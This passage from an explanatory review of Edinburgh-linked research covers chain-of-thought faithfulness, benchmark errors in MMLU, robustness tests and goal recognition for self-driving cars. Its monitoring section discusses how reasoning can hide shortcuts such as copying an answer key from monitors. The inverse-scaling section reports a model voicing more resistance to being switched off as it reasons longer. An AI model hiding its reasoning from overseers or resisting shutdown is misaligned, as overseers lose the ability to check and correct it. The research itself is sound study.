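Another common test puts a hint in the prompt, checks that it affects the answer, and looks for any mention of it in the reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models mentioned such hints less than 20% of the time. The kind of hint can greatly affect how often a model mentions it. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This may be because a harmful hint conflicts with the rest of the puzzle, so the model has to address it in its written reasoning.

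Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought can leave out a hint and still be faithful. They argue that a short text has to omit most of what happens inside a network, so the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

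The disagreement is partly about definitions. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. The 2026 version of the paper requires a faithful explanation to disclose every critical cause of the conclusion. By that standard, leaving out a decisive hint is a failure, although the paper accepts that an incomplete chain can still be informative. Both sides therefore agree that a chain of thought is not a full record. But whichever definition is used, an explanation that omits the answer key would mislead someone checking the quiz answer, because the key is the one cause that matters to them.

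Models trained to reason seem better at disclosing such influences. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mentioned cues significantly more often than other models did. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) checked whether models' reasoning and answers were consistent across pairs of related prompts, without planting hints. Reasoning models generally did better on this test too, but were still not entirely faithful.

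A correct answer is weak evidence that a model's stated reasoning is faithful. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measured how much a model relied on earlier steps that didn't logically support what it was writing. Heavy reliance on such steps was associated with greater uncertainty about the answer, but only weakly or inconsistently with whether the answer was right.

### Checking the computation behind each step

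All these tests use a model's behaviour to infer what happened inside it. During an internship at Meta, Zheng Zhao of Edinburgh and four Meta researchers developed a method that examines the computation more directly, though it checks whether a reasoning step is correct, not whether it is faithful. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders. Transcoders are related to sparse autoencoders and imitate what a component does using a small number of active features.

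For each step of reasoning, the method traces which tokens and features influenced the output and draws the result as a graph. It then describes the graph in numbers, such as how many features are active and how densely they connect. A classifier uses those numbers to predict whether the step is wrong.

The table compares it with the best of ten simpler methods on each measure. The ranking score is the percentage chance that a method rates a random wrong step as more suspect than a random correct one, so guessing scores 50. False alarms are the correct steps that a method flags when it is set to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

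| Task | Ranking score, best rival | Ranking score, graph method | False alarms, best rival | False alarms, graph method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 58.8 | 75.9 | 88.4% | 79.2% |
| Arithmetic | 76.5 | 92.5 | 63.3% | 37.1% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 62.6 | 70.2 | 86.3% | 79.6% |

The graph clearly contains information about errors that the simpler methods miss. But on the school maths problems, catching nearly all the wrong steps would also mean flagging four out of five correct steps. The signs of error also differed greatly between tasks. Zhao and colleagues say the method needs too much computation for everyday checking and present it as a way to study why reasoning fails. They corrected some faulty reasoning by changing individual features, which is evidence that those features helped cause the errors.

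A correct step can still be unfaithful, as the quiz shows. Testing faithfulness would require comparing the graph with the claim in the step. Edinburgh's driving researchers have an easier task because they can compute an explanation from the car's own planner.

### Whether partial records are useful for monitoring

Developers also read chains of thought, usually with the help of another model, to catch misbehaviour. A common reply to the argument against chains of thought is that this monitoring doesn't need a full record. If a model writes down a plan to cheat on a test, the monitor can catch it even if the text leaves out much else.

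This reply is strongest for difficult tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't perform well without it. If a model has to write out a long plan to work it out, the plan is harder to hide. A simple shortcut, such as copying an answer key, needs no written reasoning, so a monitor could easily miss it.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) accepts that partial records are useful but warns against treating evidence of faithfulness as evidence that monitoring works. A monitor can fail because the text omits something or is too difficult for it to judge. In the paper's security test, a panel of language models had trouble even though it could see the reference answer. Experts or better tools might have done better, so the paper recommends stating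 which monitor was tested and how. Results can also differ between models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

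## Robustness: whether good performance survives a change of conditions

Researchers judged DeCoRe, SpARE and similar methods mostly by scores on fixed sets of questions. People who use a model will phrase questions differently, add irrelevant details and ask about unusual cases. A model is robust if it keeps performing well when its inputs or conditions change in ways that shouldn't matter.

A model is robust if it still performs well when conditions change. This is different from average accuracy, which is the share of test questions it gets right, and from calibration, which means that its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and reports 80% confidence in every answer, so it is well calibrated on that test. If someone rewords the questions without changing their meaning and the model gets only 60 right, it isn't robust. If its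 confidence also drops to 60%, it is still calibrated, and users get a warning that they wouldn't get if it still reported 80%.

These comparisons mean little if the test itself is faulty.

### Errors in the answer key

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a widely used test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked 100 random questions from each subject. Most of the team were at Edinburgh. Fourteen experts looked for the original source of each question and marked five kinds of error:

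- The question is unclear. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that isn't there.
- The options are unclear, for example because a program split one option into two.
- No option is correct.
- More than one option is correct.
- The answer key is wrong.

They published the 5,700 checked questions as MMLU-Redux. In Virology, 57 of the 100 questions had an error, and 33 of those had the wrong answer key. After weighting subjects by size, the team estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions have an error, including 1.42% with the wrong answer key. The paper also gives a figure of "more than 9%", but its own counts add up to 338 of 5,700, or 5.9% before weighting.

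Ten leading models of the time scored 55% to 60% on Virology as a whole but 86% to 93% on its 43 sound questions, so the faulty questions had made them look much worse at virology than they were.

The Virology rankings also changed, with Llama 3.1 405B rising from 16th to joint first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet falling from first to joint fifth. These changes are less dramatic than they seem, because the old ranks appear to come from a leaderboard of more than 50 models and the new ones cover only ten. The ten models' scores were also close. The top score was 40 of 43 questions (93%) and the lowest was 37 (86%).

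One of the paper's examples must also contain a mistake. GPT-4's score in Human Sexuality supposedly fell from 91% to 43% after 17 faulty questions were removed. But 43% of the remaining 83 questions is about 36, so even with full marks on the faulty ones, GPT-4 could have scored only 53% on the original 100.

A faulty test can also make a model look better than it is. If the answer key wrongly says that Michie started his Edinburgh group in 1966, a model that has memorised the test gets the mark, while a model that gives the right date, 1963, loses it. In Professional Law and Formal Logic, models did about as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better, and Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen the questions in training. Another possible explanation is that most of the faulty questions in those two subjects have more than one correct answer, and only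 three have a wrong key, so a model could often have got the mark by choosing a correct option that happened to match the key.

### Swapped names in Python

Even if the answer key is right, a model may reach its answers by a shortcut that works only on familiar material. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) looked for such a shortcut in computer code. Three of the four authors were at Edinburgh, and the fourth was at Heriot-Watt.

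In the programming language Python, `len` gives the length of something and `print` displays it. A program can swap the two names, as in the first line here:

```
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

The task is to finish the function. Normally the answer would be `print(len(x))`. After `len` and `print` are swapped, it is `len(print(x))`, because `print` now measures the length and `len` displays it.

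The general principle is that a known change to the input should produce a matching change in the output:

$$f(T_g(x))=S_g(f(x))$$

Here $f$ gives the correct output for input $x$, $T_g$ is the change to the input, and $S_g$ is the matching change to the output. If $T_g$ swaps two function names, $S_g$ swaps them in the answer too. If $T_g$ adds an irrelevant sentence to a question, $S_g$ leaves the correct answer unchanged.

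The team took 1,000 functions from public code and added code before each one that swapped two built-in names. They then compared the probabilities that 31 models gave to the original ending, which was now wrong, and to the same ending with the names swapped, which was now right. Every model gave the wrong ending a higher probability every time.

The paper's title is therefore slightly misleading. Larger models couldn't fail more often, since accuracy was already zero. But in some families they preferred the wrong code more strongly, as measured by the loss:

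$$L=-\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{right})+P(\text{wrong})}$$

The loss rose with model size in Meta's OPT and OpenAI's GPT-3 families. On logarithmic scales, the correlation was 0.94 for OPT, based on only six models, and 0.97 for GPT-3, based on only four. In Salesforce's CodeGen family, which had extra training on code, size made little difference.

The team gave chat models both versions of each program and asked which was more likely to be correct. They asked twice, reversing the order the second time, so a model that always chose the first program would have scored 50%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored under 4%, and two Claude models scored 10% to 18%. Scores this far below 50% mean that the familiar code misled the models into choosing the wrong program.

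In one conversation, ChatGPT correctly explained what the swap did and then gave the wrong code again. The paper reports that GPT-4 failed even with hints, but in the paper's transcript GPT-4 gave the correct answer, `len(print(x))`, after the second hint.

Memorisation could explain part of the main result. The wrong endings were real code from popular public projects, which the models may have seen in training, and larger models tend to memorise more. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because the models also failed on short examples the team wrote by hand, like `print_len`.

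### Longer reasoning, lower accuracy

Developers often improve a model's answers by letting it write a longer chain of thought. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where this makes the answers worse. Gema, an Edinburgh researcher, did the work on an Anthropic fellowship, with co-authors from both institutions and elsewhere. The team tested nine models: three from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4), three from OpenAI (o3-mini, o4-mini and o3), and the open models DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ 32B.

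They compared short and long reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they told the model how much to reason, up to 16,384 tokens for some models. In the natural version, they didn't specify a length, collected five answers to each question, and compared the shortest with the longest. Each question appears at every length, so harder questions can't explain the difference. But a model may write more because its reasoning is already going wrong, so only the controlled version tests whether extra reasoning causes the errors.

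In the counting tasks with distractions, the correct answer is always 2. In one example, you have a board game and a video game. There is a 13% chance that they are imported and a 61% chance that they came from certain friends. A friend thinks you probably have an even number of games and no more than 38. How many games do you have? With reasoning off, Opus 4 answered 2. With the longest reasoning budget, it considered 2 several times but settled on 26, because 13 × 2 = 26.

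All three Claude models got worse at these questions in the controlled version. OpenAI's models were mostly unaffected by the distractions but had trouble with questions that resembled a famous paradox. One such question mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are (the answer is 1). o3 did better when extra distractions made the paradox harder to recognise.

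The models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, but with longer reasoning Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress. For one student with a grade of 7.3, it predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a little and 5 with a lot. Giving the models examples of students with known grades largely fixed the problem, except for o3-mini.

**Logic puzzles.** Each puzzle gives dozens of clues for working out, for example, which person in a row plays tennis. In the natural version, longer answers were less accurate for all nine models, and the longest ones were full of second-guessing. In the controlled version, four models improved with more reasoning and the other five showed no clear trend. In these puzzles, long reasoning therefore seems more likely to result from difficulty than to cause it.

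The team also used 15 existing sets of questions about behaviour relevant to AI risk. In one set, Survival Instinct, the model is told, for example, that a better assistant will replace it and asked whether it is okay with being unplugged.

The table gives some of the main results. The DeepSeek figures are from the natural version and the rest are from the controlled one.

| Task and model | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
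|---|---|---|
| Counting, maths distractions, Opus 4 | nearly 100% | 85–90% |
| Counting, Python distractions, Opus 4 | nearly 100% | about 80% |
| Counting, five maths distractions, DeepSeek R1 | 70% | 30% |
| Accepts being switched off, Sonnet 4 | 60% | 47% |
| Accepts being switched off, o3 | 72% | 76% |

On the Survival Instinct set, Sonnet 4 was the only model that consistently expressed more self-preservation as it reasoned for longer. This result needs particular caution. The test measures which of two statements a model picks, not what the model would do to avoid being switched off. Sonnet 4's responses often included doubts about whether its stated preference was real or simulated. The researchers also focused on this set because it showed a clear pattern, while most of the others showed little or no change.

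The controlled prompt was also rather artificial, because it ordered models in capital letters to use all their reasoning tokens. However, the Claude models still got worse at counting with maths distractions when the prompt made using the full budget optional.

### Are the tests too contrived?

A critic could reasonably say that a model can fail these tests and still be reliable in normal use, since hardly anyone swaps `len` and `print`, or lists irrelevant percentages before asking how many games they own. Gema and colleagues' own results partly support this. Longer reasoning did no noticeable harm on ordinary school arithmetic, even with simple irrelevant details added. Distractions about philosophy or psychology lowered accuracy by at most two points.

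Ordinary tests can't reveal the shortcut, because in normal code a model that understands what `len` does will write the same thing as a model that only knows where `len` usually appears. The swap makes their answers differ. Failing such an unusual test is therefore good evidence that a model relies on a shortcut, though it is poor evidence of how often the shortcut causes trouble.

Some real tasks do resemble the counting questions. A chatbot that searches the web often retrieves related but unhelpful passages, like the one about Target that probably misled a model in Edinburgh's customer-service project. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the comparison of short and long answers on other benchmarks. Without distractions, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two. With irrelevant material designed to mislead, longer answers were less accurate on every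 benchmark and for every model in the comparison. The models again chose the length of their own answers, so confusion may have caused some of the extra length.

### Newer models

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists the Python swap as a known failure but repeats the 2023 example without a new test. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports a newer, related test of whether models could still follow Python programs after someone renamed the variables or rewrote the code without changing what it does. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 99.24% on the original programs but only about 76.4% after either change.

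That is a large drop for a model that had seemed nearly perfect, and GPT-5.2 may have seen the original programs in training. But two quite different changes led to almost the same score, which is odd and may point to a problem in the test. Renaming lowered scores by only 4.3 points on average across the models. It is also a milder change than swapping, because it removes a helpful name without adding a misleading one. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) warns that sensitivity to names doesn't by itself reveal what is happening inside the model.

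*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and cites cases where a model reached the right answer and then abandoned it. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), two reasoning models both accepted the same 78 false definitions that at least one model without reasoning had rejected. Sometimes a reasoning model identified the problem and then dismissed it. The count is one-sided because it leaves out the false definitions that only the reasoning models rejected.

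Training may be able to fix the problem. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes audio models whose accuracy fell or fluctuated as they reasoned for longer. After the researchers based the training reward on the reasoning as well as the answer, longer reasoning improved accuracy up to a point. With a penalty for overlong reasoning, the best model scored 77.1% using about 35 to 40 tokens.

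None of these studies tested the leading models of 2026 on the original swap or counting questions, so it is uncertain whether those models would also fail them. A new test would need fresh questions, because both teams published their data and newer models may have learned the answers.

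## Inferring the goals of other drivers

A self-driving car meets new conditions at every junction, in large part because the other drivers have different goals. Edinburgh researchers have built several systems that use another car's movements so far to estimate where it is heading, a task known as goal recognition.

In this work, a goal is a place on the road, such as a junction exit, and sometimes a speed as well, since a driver may want to stop at a certain spot. Goal recognition gives a probability to each possible goal $G$ of another car, based on $s_{1:t}$, the traffic movements observed up to time $t$:

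$$P(G\mid s_{1:t})$$

Trajectory prediction, a related task, forecasts where the other car will be at each moment over the next few seconds. Cars with different goals can move identically until they reach the junction, and cars can also take different paths to the same goal. A driver's intentions, in the everyday sense, include the reason for the journey, but a goal does not. Two drivers who will both take the next exit have the same goal, even if one is going to the hospital and the other to the pub.

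*Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Brewitt, 2020), a blog post for Edinburgh's Autonomous Agents Research Group, describes a self-driving car waiting to turn left at a junction. Another car has right of way but has stopped to let an oncoming car pass. A driver going straight on would have no reason to stop, so this one is probably waiting to turn across the oncoming car's path. The self-driving car can safely go while the other car waits. A car that always gave way to traffic with priority would wait longer.

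### How IGP2 works

The system in that example is IGP2, which Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues (2020) presented in a paper with the same title as the blog post. All seven authors were affiliated with Five AI, a British self-driving company, and five were also at Edinburgh. The researchers assumed that every driver is trying to reach one of a limited set of goals by performing a sequence of standard manoeuvres.

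The manoeuvres are following a lane, changing lane, turning, giving way and stopping. Each has rules for when it can begin and end. For example, a car can change lane to the left only if there is a lane on that side going the same way. IGP2 joins manoeuvres into macro actions, such as "Exit right", which means following the lane to the turning, giving way and turning right. Planning with macro actions keeps the search short.

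For each nearby car, IGP2 lists possible goals from the road layout, such as the visible end of the car's road and of any connecting roads. It can also add goals based on the traffic. For example, if a car stops behind a queue and leaves a gap, IGP2 adds the goal of stopping there, which amounts to letting someone in.

The next stage is inverse planning. Ordinary planning starts from a goal and works out what to do, while inverse planning starts from what someone did and works out which goal would make it sensible. The idea comes from Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner's work on recognising plans, and from research by Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum on how people understand actions. For every goal, IGP2 uses a standard search method called A* to find two routes:

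- The best route to the goal from the point where the car first came into view. Its reward is $\hat r$.
- The route the car has actually begun, completed in the best way from its current position. Its reward is $\bar r$.

The reward combines driving time, smoothness, the sharpness of bends and the distance to the car in front. The likelihood of the observed driving, if the goal is $G$, depends on the difference between the two rewards:

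$$L(s_{1:t}\mid G)=e^{\beta(\bar r-\hat r)}$$

If the driver has done exactly what the goal calls for, the rewards are equal and the likelihood is 1. It falls towards 0 as the driving gets worse for that goal, and $\beta$ sets how quickly. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihood with $P(G)$, the probability of the goal before anyone observed the driving:

$$P(G\mid s_{1:t})=\frac{L(s_{1:t}\mid G)\,P(G)}{\sum_{G'}L(s_{1:t}\mid G')\,P(G')}$$

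Suppose a car on a roundabout moves to the outer lane and slows down. If it is taking the next exit, its reward is only 0.1 below that of the best route. If it is going further round, slowing down was a waste of time, and the shortfall is 2. With equal prior probabilities and $\beta=1$, the value the team used:

$$P(\text{next exit})=\frac{e^{-0.1}}{e^{-0.1}+e^{-2}}=\frac{0.905}{0.905+0.135}\approx 0.87$$

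That leaves about 0.13 for going further round.

IGP2 also predicts trajectories. In the tests, it kept up to two paths to each goal and gave each path a probability proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ is the path's reward, so the path with the higher reward got the higher probability.

Finally, it plans the self-driving car's own route by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and records which first moves tend to turn out well. The team ran this once a second, with 30 simulations each time:

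1. Draw a goal and a path for every other car at random, according to their probabilities. In the roundabout example, the other car would take the next exit in about 26 of the 30 simulations.
2. Choose a macro action for the self-driving car, favouring those that have scored well but still trying some that have had few attempts.
3. Simulate the traffic until that macro action ends, then choose another, up to a maximum of five.
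4. Score the outcome. Reaching the goal earns the reward for the trip, and a collision scores −1.
5. Use the score to update the estimated value of each macro action in the sequence.

The car then carries out whichever first macro action has the highest value. Because the simulations draw goals at random, a move that is safe only if the other driver takes the exit will cause trouble in some of them, which lowers its value.

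Surprisingly, a simulation that reaches the maximum depth without reaching the goal scores −1, the same as a crash.

IGP2 uses the same macro actions to predict what other drivers will do and to plan its own route. *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (2022) uses IGP2 to generate explanations for passengers because these shared actions make it convenient to do so.

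### Driving times in simulation

Albrecht and colleagues built four simulated scenarios and ran each 100 times with different starting positions and speeds. In one, a car cuts in ahead of the self-driving car before slowing down for an exit. The others are a give-way junction like Brewitt's, a roundabout that another car is about to leave, and a queue where a driver leaves a gap. The table gives the average driving time in seconds.

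| How the car predicts other drivers | Car ahead exits | Give-way junction | Roundabout | Gap in a queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGP2 | 5.97 | 7.24 | 8.54 | 10.83 |
| IGP2, most probable goal and path only | 5.99 | 7.23 | 8.36 | 10.40 |
| Constant speed | 6.04 | 9.80 | 10.49 | 12.83 |
| Constant speed, averaged over two seconds | 6.01 | 11.31 | 10.49 | 13.59 |
| Constant speed, and always give way | 6.01 | 12.89 | 10.90 | 16.78 |

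IGP2 saved almost six seconds at the junction and in the queue compared with always giving way. Compared with the constant-speed method, which is a more demanding comparison, it saved about 2 to 2.6 seconds in the last three scenarios. In the first scenario, every method changed lane to avoid the slowing car, though IGP2 did so earlier.

The team also tested the methods on ten routes in each of two randomly generated towns. IGP2 and the always-give-way method completed all of them, and Brewitt reports that IGP2 was faster in almost every case. A method that planned only one macro action ahead kept taking wrong turns and completed none.

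However, the simulated drivers chose from the same manoeuvres that IGP2 used to interpret them, while real driving is more varied. When Edinburgh researchers later ran IGP2's goal recognition on recordings of real traffic, it found no plan to the driver's true goal in 1% to 10% of cases, depending on the location, and so gave that goal a probability of zero.

### GRIT: decision trees that a solver can check

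In *GRIT*, Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues (2021) included those recordings in their tests. Of the methods they compared, IGP2 was the only one too slow to run in real time, and its searches are too complicated for formal verification. GRIT keeps Bayes' rule but replaces the searches with decision trees learned from data.

Each tree uses up to seven questions about a car, such as whether it is in the right lane for a goal, its speed, or its angle within the lane. The likelihood starts at 0.5, and each answer multiplies it by a weight. In one example, a car is in the lane for going straight on (weight 1.97) but angled more than 0.05 radians (about three degrees) to the left (weight 0.30). The likelihood of going straight on is therefore $0.5\times1.97\times0.30$, or about 0.3.

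The weights come from counting. Apart from a small correction for rare cases, the likelihood at point $n$ in the tree is:

$$L_n=\frac{a_n}{a_n+b_n}$$

Here $a_n$ is the share of training examples with that goal that reach point $n$, and $b_n$ is the share of the other examples that reach it. If 60% of the examples with the goal and 20% of the others reach it, the likelihood is 0.75. The weight for each answer is the likelihood after that answer divided by the likelihood before it.

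The recordings came from drones above three German junctions (the inD dataset) and one roundabout (the rounD dataset). The researchers counted how often each method gave the highest probability to the true goal. An LSTM, a neural network that uses a car's whole movement history, was the most accurate overall. GRIT was about as accurate at two junctions and slightly less accurate at the third and at the roundabout. IGP2 was less accurate than both. Learning from data didn't always help, since a second neural network, adapted from a trajectory prediction system, did much worse than the other methods until the cars had almost reached their goals.

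The researchers could also prove things about GRIT's trees. They translated the trees into logic and gave them to Z3, a program that searches for any input that would break a stated rule. If Z3 shows that there is none, the rule holds for every possible input. Each check took an average of 65.2 milliseconds per tree. These are some of the results:

- At a T-junction, if a car is in the left-turn lane, turning left always gets the highest probability. Z3 proved this.
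- The same rule for the straight-on lane failed. Z3 found a case where going straight on had a probability of only 0.2014. The team then proved that it is always above 0.2.
- Being in the correct lane for a goal never makes that goal less likely, if everything else stays the same. This held for 43 of the 47 trees.
- If a car has stopped with no stopped car in front, an oncoming car in its path never makes a turn across that path less likely. This held for 44 of the 47.

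In the straight-on counterexample, the car has a speed of zero and is still decelerating, which a real car could do only at the instant it stops. Z3 checks such cases even if they never happen on the road, so a failure may be harmless, though a proof is still strong evidence. After examining the counterexamples, the researchers concluded that the trees' predictions were reasonable and their own expectations had been wrong. They may be right, but if people drop a rule whenever a tree breaks it, the check is more useful for debugging than as a guarantee. The proofs also show only what the trees will output, not whether the output is correct.

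### GOFI: hidden pedestrians and cars

A driver may also be reacting to something that the self-driving car can't see. Suppose the car ahead slows down before a junction. It may be about to turn, or it may be going straight on and slowing for a crossing pedestrian whom it hides from the self-driving car. IGP2 would consider only the first explanation.

Hanna, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles*, extended IGP2 to consider both. Their method, GOFI, does inverse planning for every combination of a goal $g$ and a hidden situation $z$:

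$$P(g,z\mid s_{1:t})\propto e^{\beta(c^\star-c^+)}\,P(g)\,P(z)$$

GOFI uses costs instead of rewards. It calculates the cost of the best route, $c^\star$, and the cost of the observed route completed in the best way, $c^+$, both as if $z$ were true.

The table shows the calculation for the pedestrian example, with invented costs, equal prior probabilities for the two goals, and the team's prior probability of 0.1 that someone is hidden.

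| Goal | Hidden pedestrian? | Excess cost, $c^+-c^\star$ | Likelihood × $P(z)$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | No | 3 | 0.045 | 4% |
| Straight on | Yes | 0.1 | 0.090 | 9% |
| Turn | No | 0.1 | 0.814 | 78% |
| Turn | Yes | 0.1 | 0.090 | 9% |

A driver going straight on has little reason to slow down on a clear road, but would slow down for a pedestrian. Seeing the car slow down therefore raises the probability of a hidden pedestrian from 10% to about 17%. The probability that the driver is going straight on is 13%, compared with 5% if the system never considers hidden people. The planner would then include a pedestrian in about one simulation in six, which may be enough to make it slow down. If it planned only for the most probable case, it would ignore the pedestrian.

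Hanna and colleagues tested GOFI in four simulated scenarios, each with one visible car, two possible goals and one hidden object. The hidden objects were the pedestrian, a stopped car that the visible car overtook, an oncoming car behind a building, and a stopped car around a corner. In each scenario, the self-driving car could not see the hidden object at first and had to infer that it was there. GOFI finished more runs without a collision than a goals-only version or a version that planned for the single most probable case.

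In every scenario except the one with the corner, the team then let the self-driving car see the object once it came into view. GOFI avoided every collision. The goals-only version still had some collisions because the planner updated only once a second and sometimes reacted too late.

GOFI needs a lot of computation because it makes two plans for every combination of goal and hidden situation, and $k$ possible hiding places give $2^k$ hidden situations. With three goals and five hiding places, that is $2\times3\times32=192$ plans for one car, although a computer could make them in parallel. GOFI also inferred goals less accurately than the goals-only version in tests where nothing was hidden.

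### OGRIT: missing data and new roads

GRIT needs a full view of the surrounding traffic and separate trees for every location. *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (Brewitt, Tamborski and colleagues, 2023) addressed both problems with a new version called OGRIT.

If a building hides the oncoming lane, the speed of any oncoming car is missing from the data. OGRIT adds a yes-or-no feature for whether that speed is missing, and a decision tree can use the speed only after checking that it is available. Normal training adds one test at a time and keeps those that immediately improve the predictions. The availability check often doesn't improve them by itself, so normal training might never add it. OGRIT's training therefore evaluates the check together with the speed test that would follow it. Unlike GOFI, OGRIT doesn't infer what is in the hidden area.

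OGRIT has one tree for each type of goal, such as leaving a roundabout, instead of one for each exit, so that it can work in new locations. The team marked the hidden areas in recordings from 11 locations: the four that GRIT had used and seven roundabouts from a third dataset, OpenDD.

At the four locations used for GRIT, OGRIT assigned the true goal a higher average probability than GRIT did, although GRIT had to run without any feature that might be missing. OGRIT also performed nearly as well as a version with nothing hidden from view. The LSTM was again the most accurate overall.

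The researchers then trained the methods on the OpenDD roundabouts and tested them on the rounD roundabout. OGRIT did much better than IGP2 but worse than the LSTM. For this test they limited OGRIT to one feature, the car's angle to the goal, which they had chosen because it generalised well. Success with one feature on one more roundabout is only modest evidence that OGRIT would work on unfamiliar roads in general.

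OGRIT took an average of 26 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 4.9 for GRIT, and both are fast enough for real-time use. Z3 proved two of the three rules the team tried:

- If a car can either go straight on or exit left, hiding the oncoming traffic never makes OGRIT more certain of its goal.
- Drivers rarely leave a roundabout by the road they came in on, which is the fourth exit at the rounD roundabout. For a car 50 metres from an exit and pointing straight along its lane, knowing that this is the fourth exit never makes it more likely than if the exit's number were hidden.

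The third rule was that a stopped car is more likely to be turning right if the oncoming lane is hidden than if it is visibly empty. Z3 found a counterexample in which another car was stopped 8.5 metres ahead, which would explain why the driver had stopped.

### Lost, drunk and deceptive drivers

Inverse planning relies on drivers behaving fairly sensibly. A drunk driver who brakes and swerves at random may fit none of the possible goals, but this can't be seen from the final probabilities. In the roundabout example, shortfalls of 0.1 and 2 gave probabilities of 0.87 and 0.13. Shortfalls of 5 and 6.9 would give the same probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the shortfalls.

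The higher likelihood is 0.905 in the first case but only 0.007 in the second. If every likelihood is low, a system could treat that as a warning and label the goal "unknown". Brewitt suggested detecting unrecognised goals as future work for IGP2, and Brewitt, Tamborski and colleagues suggested it again for OGRIT.

The decision trees can also infer the wrong goal for a drunk driver. A car drifting three degrees to the left may look as if it is about to turn.

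A lost driver may change goals halfway, but GOFI assumes that each driver's goal stays the same. Suppose someone slows down for an exit, realises it is the wrong one and carries on. IGP2 will keep counting the lost time against the driver's real goal until the car has passed the exit. The decision trees should recover sooner because they look mainly at what the car is doing now. However, GRIT's dataset excludes any recording in which the driver reached none of the listed goals, so its accuracy figures may leave out some of the strangest driving.

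In a test of something close to deception, the other car in the roundabout and queue scenarios slowed down as if to exit or stop, then suddenly sped up and went straight on. The version of IGP2 that considered only the most probable goal and path had collisions in 2% to 3% of runs, while the full version had none. In each collision, the other car hit the self-driving car. This supports keeping less probable goals in the simulations, but the evidence is limited. If each scenario was run 100 times, as in the main tests, a system with a true collision rate of 3% would have about a one in 20 chance of completing all 100 runs of a scenario without a collision.

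A more convincing deception could defeat the full version too. If it reduced the probability of the driver's real goal to 1%, there would be a 74% chance that none of the 30 simulations included that goal.

### Five AI and the learned driving systems of 2026

Five AI planned to run robotaxis but switched to selling to other businesses, and then put itself up for sale, according to PYMNTS's *Bosch Acquires UK Autonomous Driving Firm Five AI*. When the German company Bosch bought it in April 2022, it had 140 employees and was working mainly on a platform for developing and testing self-driving software, as Associated Press' *Germany’s Bosch buys British automated driving startup Five* (2022) reported. It still works on testing, and Vimal (2026) reports in *Five AI wins UK CAM Pathfinder funding for AV simulation tech* that the UK government is funding its simulation technology.

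None of the papers on IGP2, GRIT, GOFI or OGRIT describes a test on a real car in traffic. The group has released IGP2 as open-source software that works with the CARLA driving simulator. The released software doesn't support traffic signals, so it can't use a red light to explain why a car has stopped.

The industry has meanwhile moved towards end-to-end learning, in which a neural network turns sensor data directly into driving decisions, with no need for a separate stage that estimates other drivers' goals. Tesla and the London company Wayve both take this approach, according to TimesLIVE's *The startup teaching cars to drive like humans, not computers* (2026). Mercedes-Benz has agreed to put Wayve's system in its cars within two years, according to Lambert's *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* (2026).

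It is hard to tell why an end-to-end system made a particular decision. Waymo, which offers paid driverless rides in about a dozen cities, combines end-to-end learning with hand-written rules and maps because it thinks learning alone can't guarantee safety. Wayve's engineers argue that hand-written rules fail in unusual situations because nobody can anticipate them all.

The Edinburgh results give some support to both companies. IGP2 sometimes couldn't find a plan for what a real driver was doing because its manoeuvres were fixed, and the LSTM was more accurate overall than the trees. But the researchers could prove rules about the trees, which they couldn't do for the LSTM, and a network that drives a whole car is much larger than the LSTM. A small, fast tree might therefore be a useful check on a learned driving system, although it would be wrong more often than a good network.

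Neither approach has solved the problem of rare events. Experts often give the example of a ball rolling into the street, according to The Independent's *How AI is accelerating the self-driving car push amid race with China*. A human driver slows down automatically, since a child may be running after it. GOFI could include a hidden child among its possible situations if a designer had thought to list one. But it infers hidden people from the way other cars move, so on an otherwise empty street the ball would not change its estimate.

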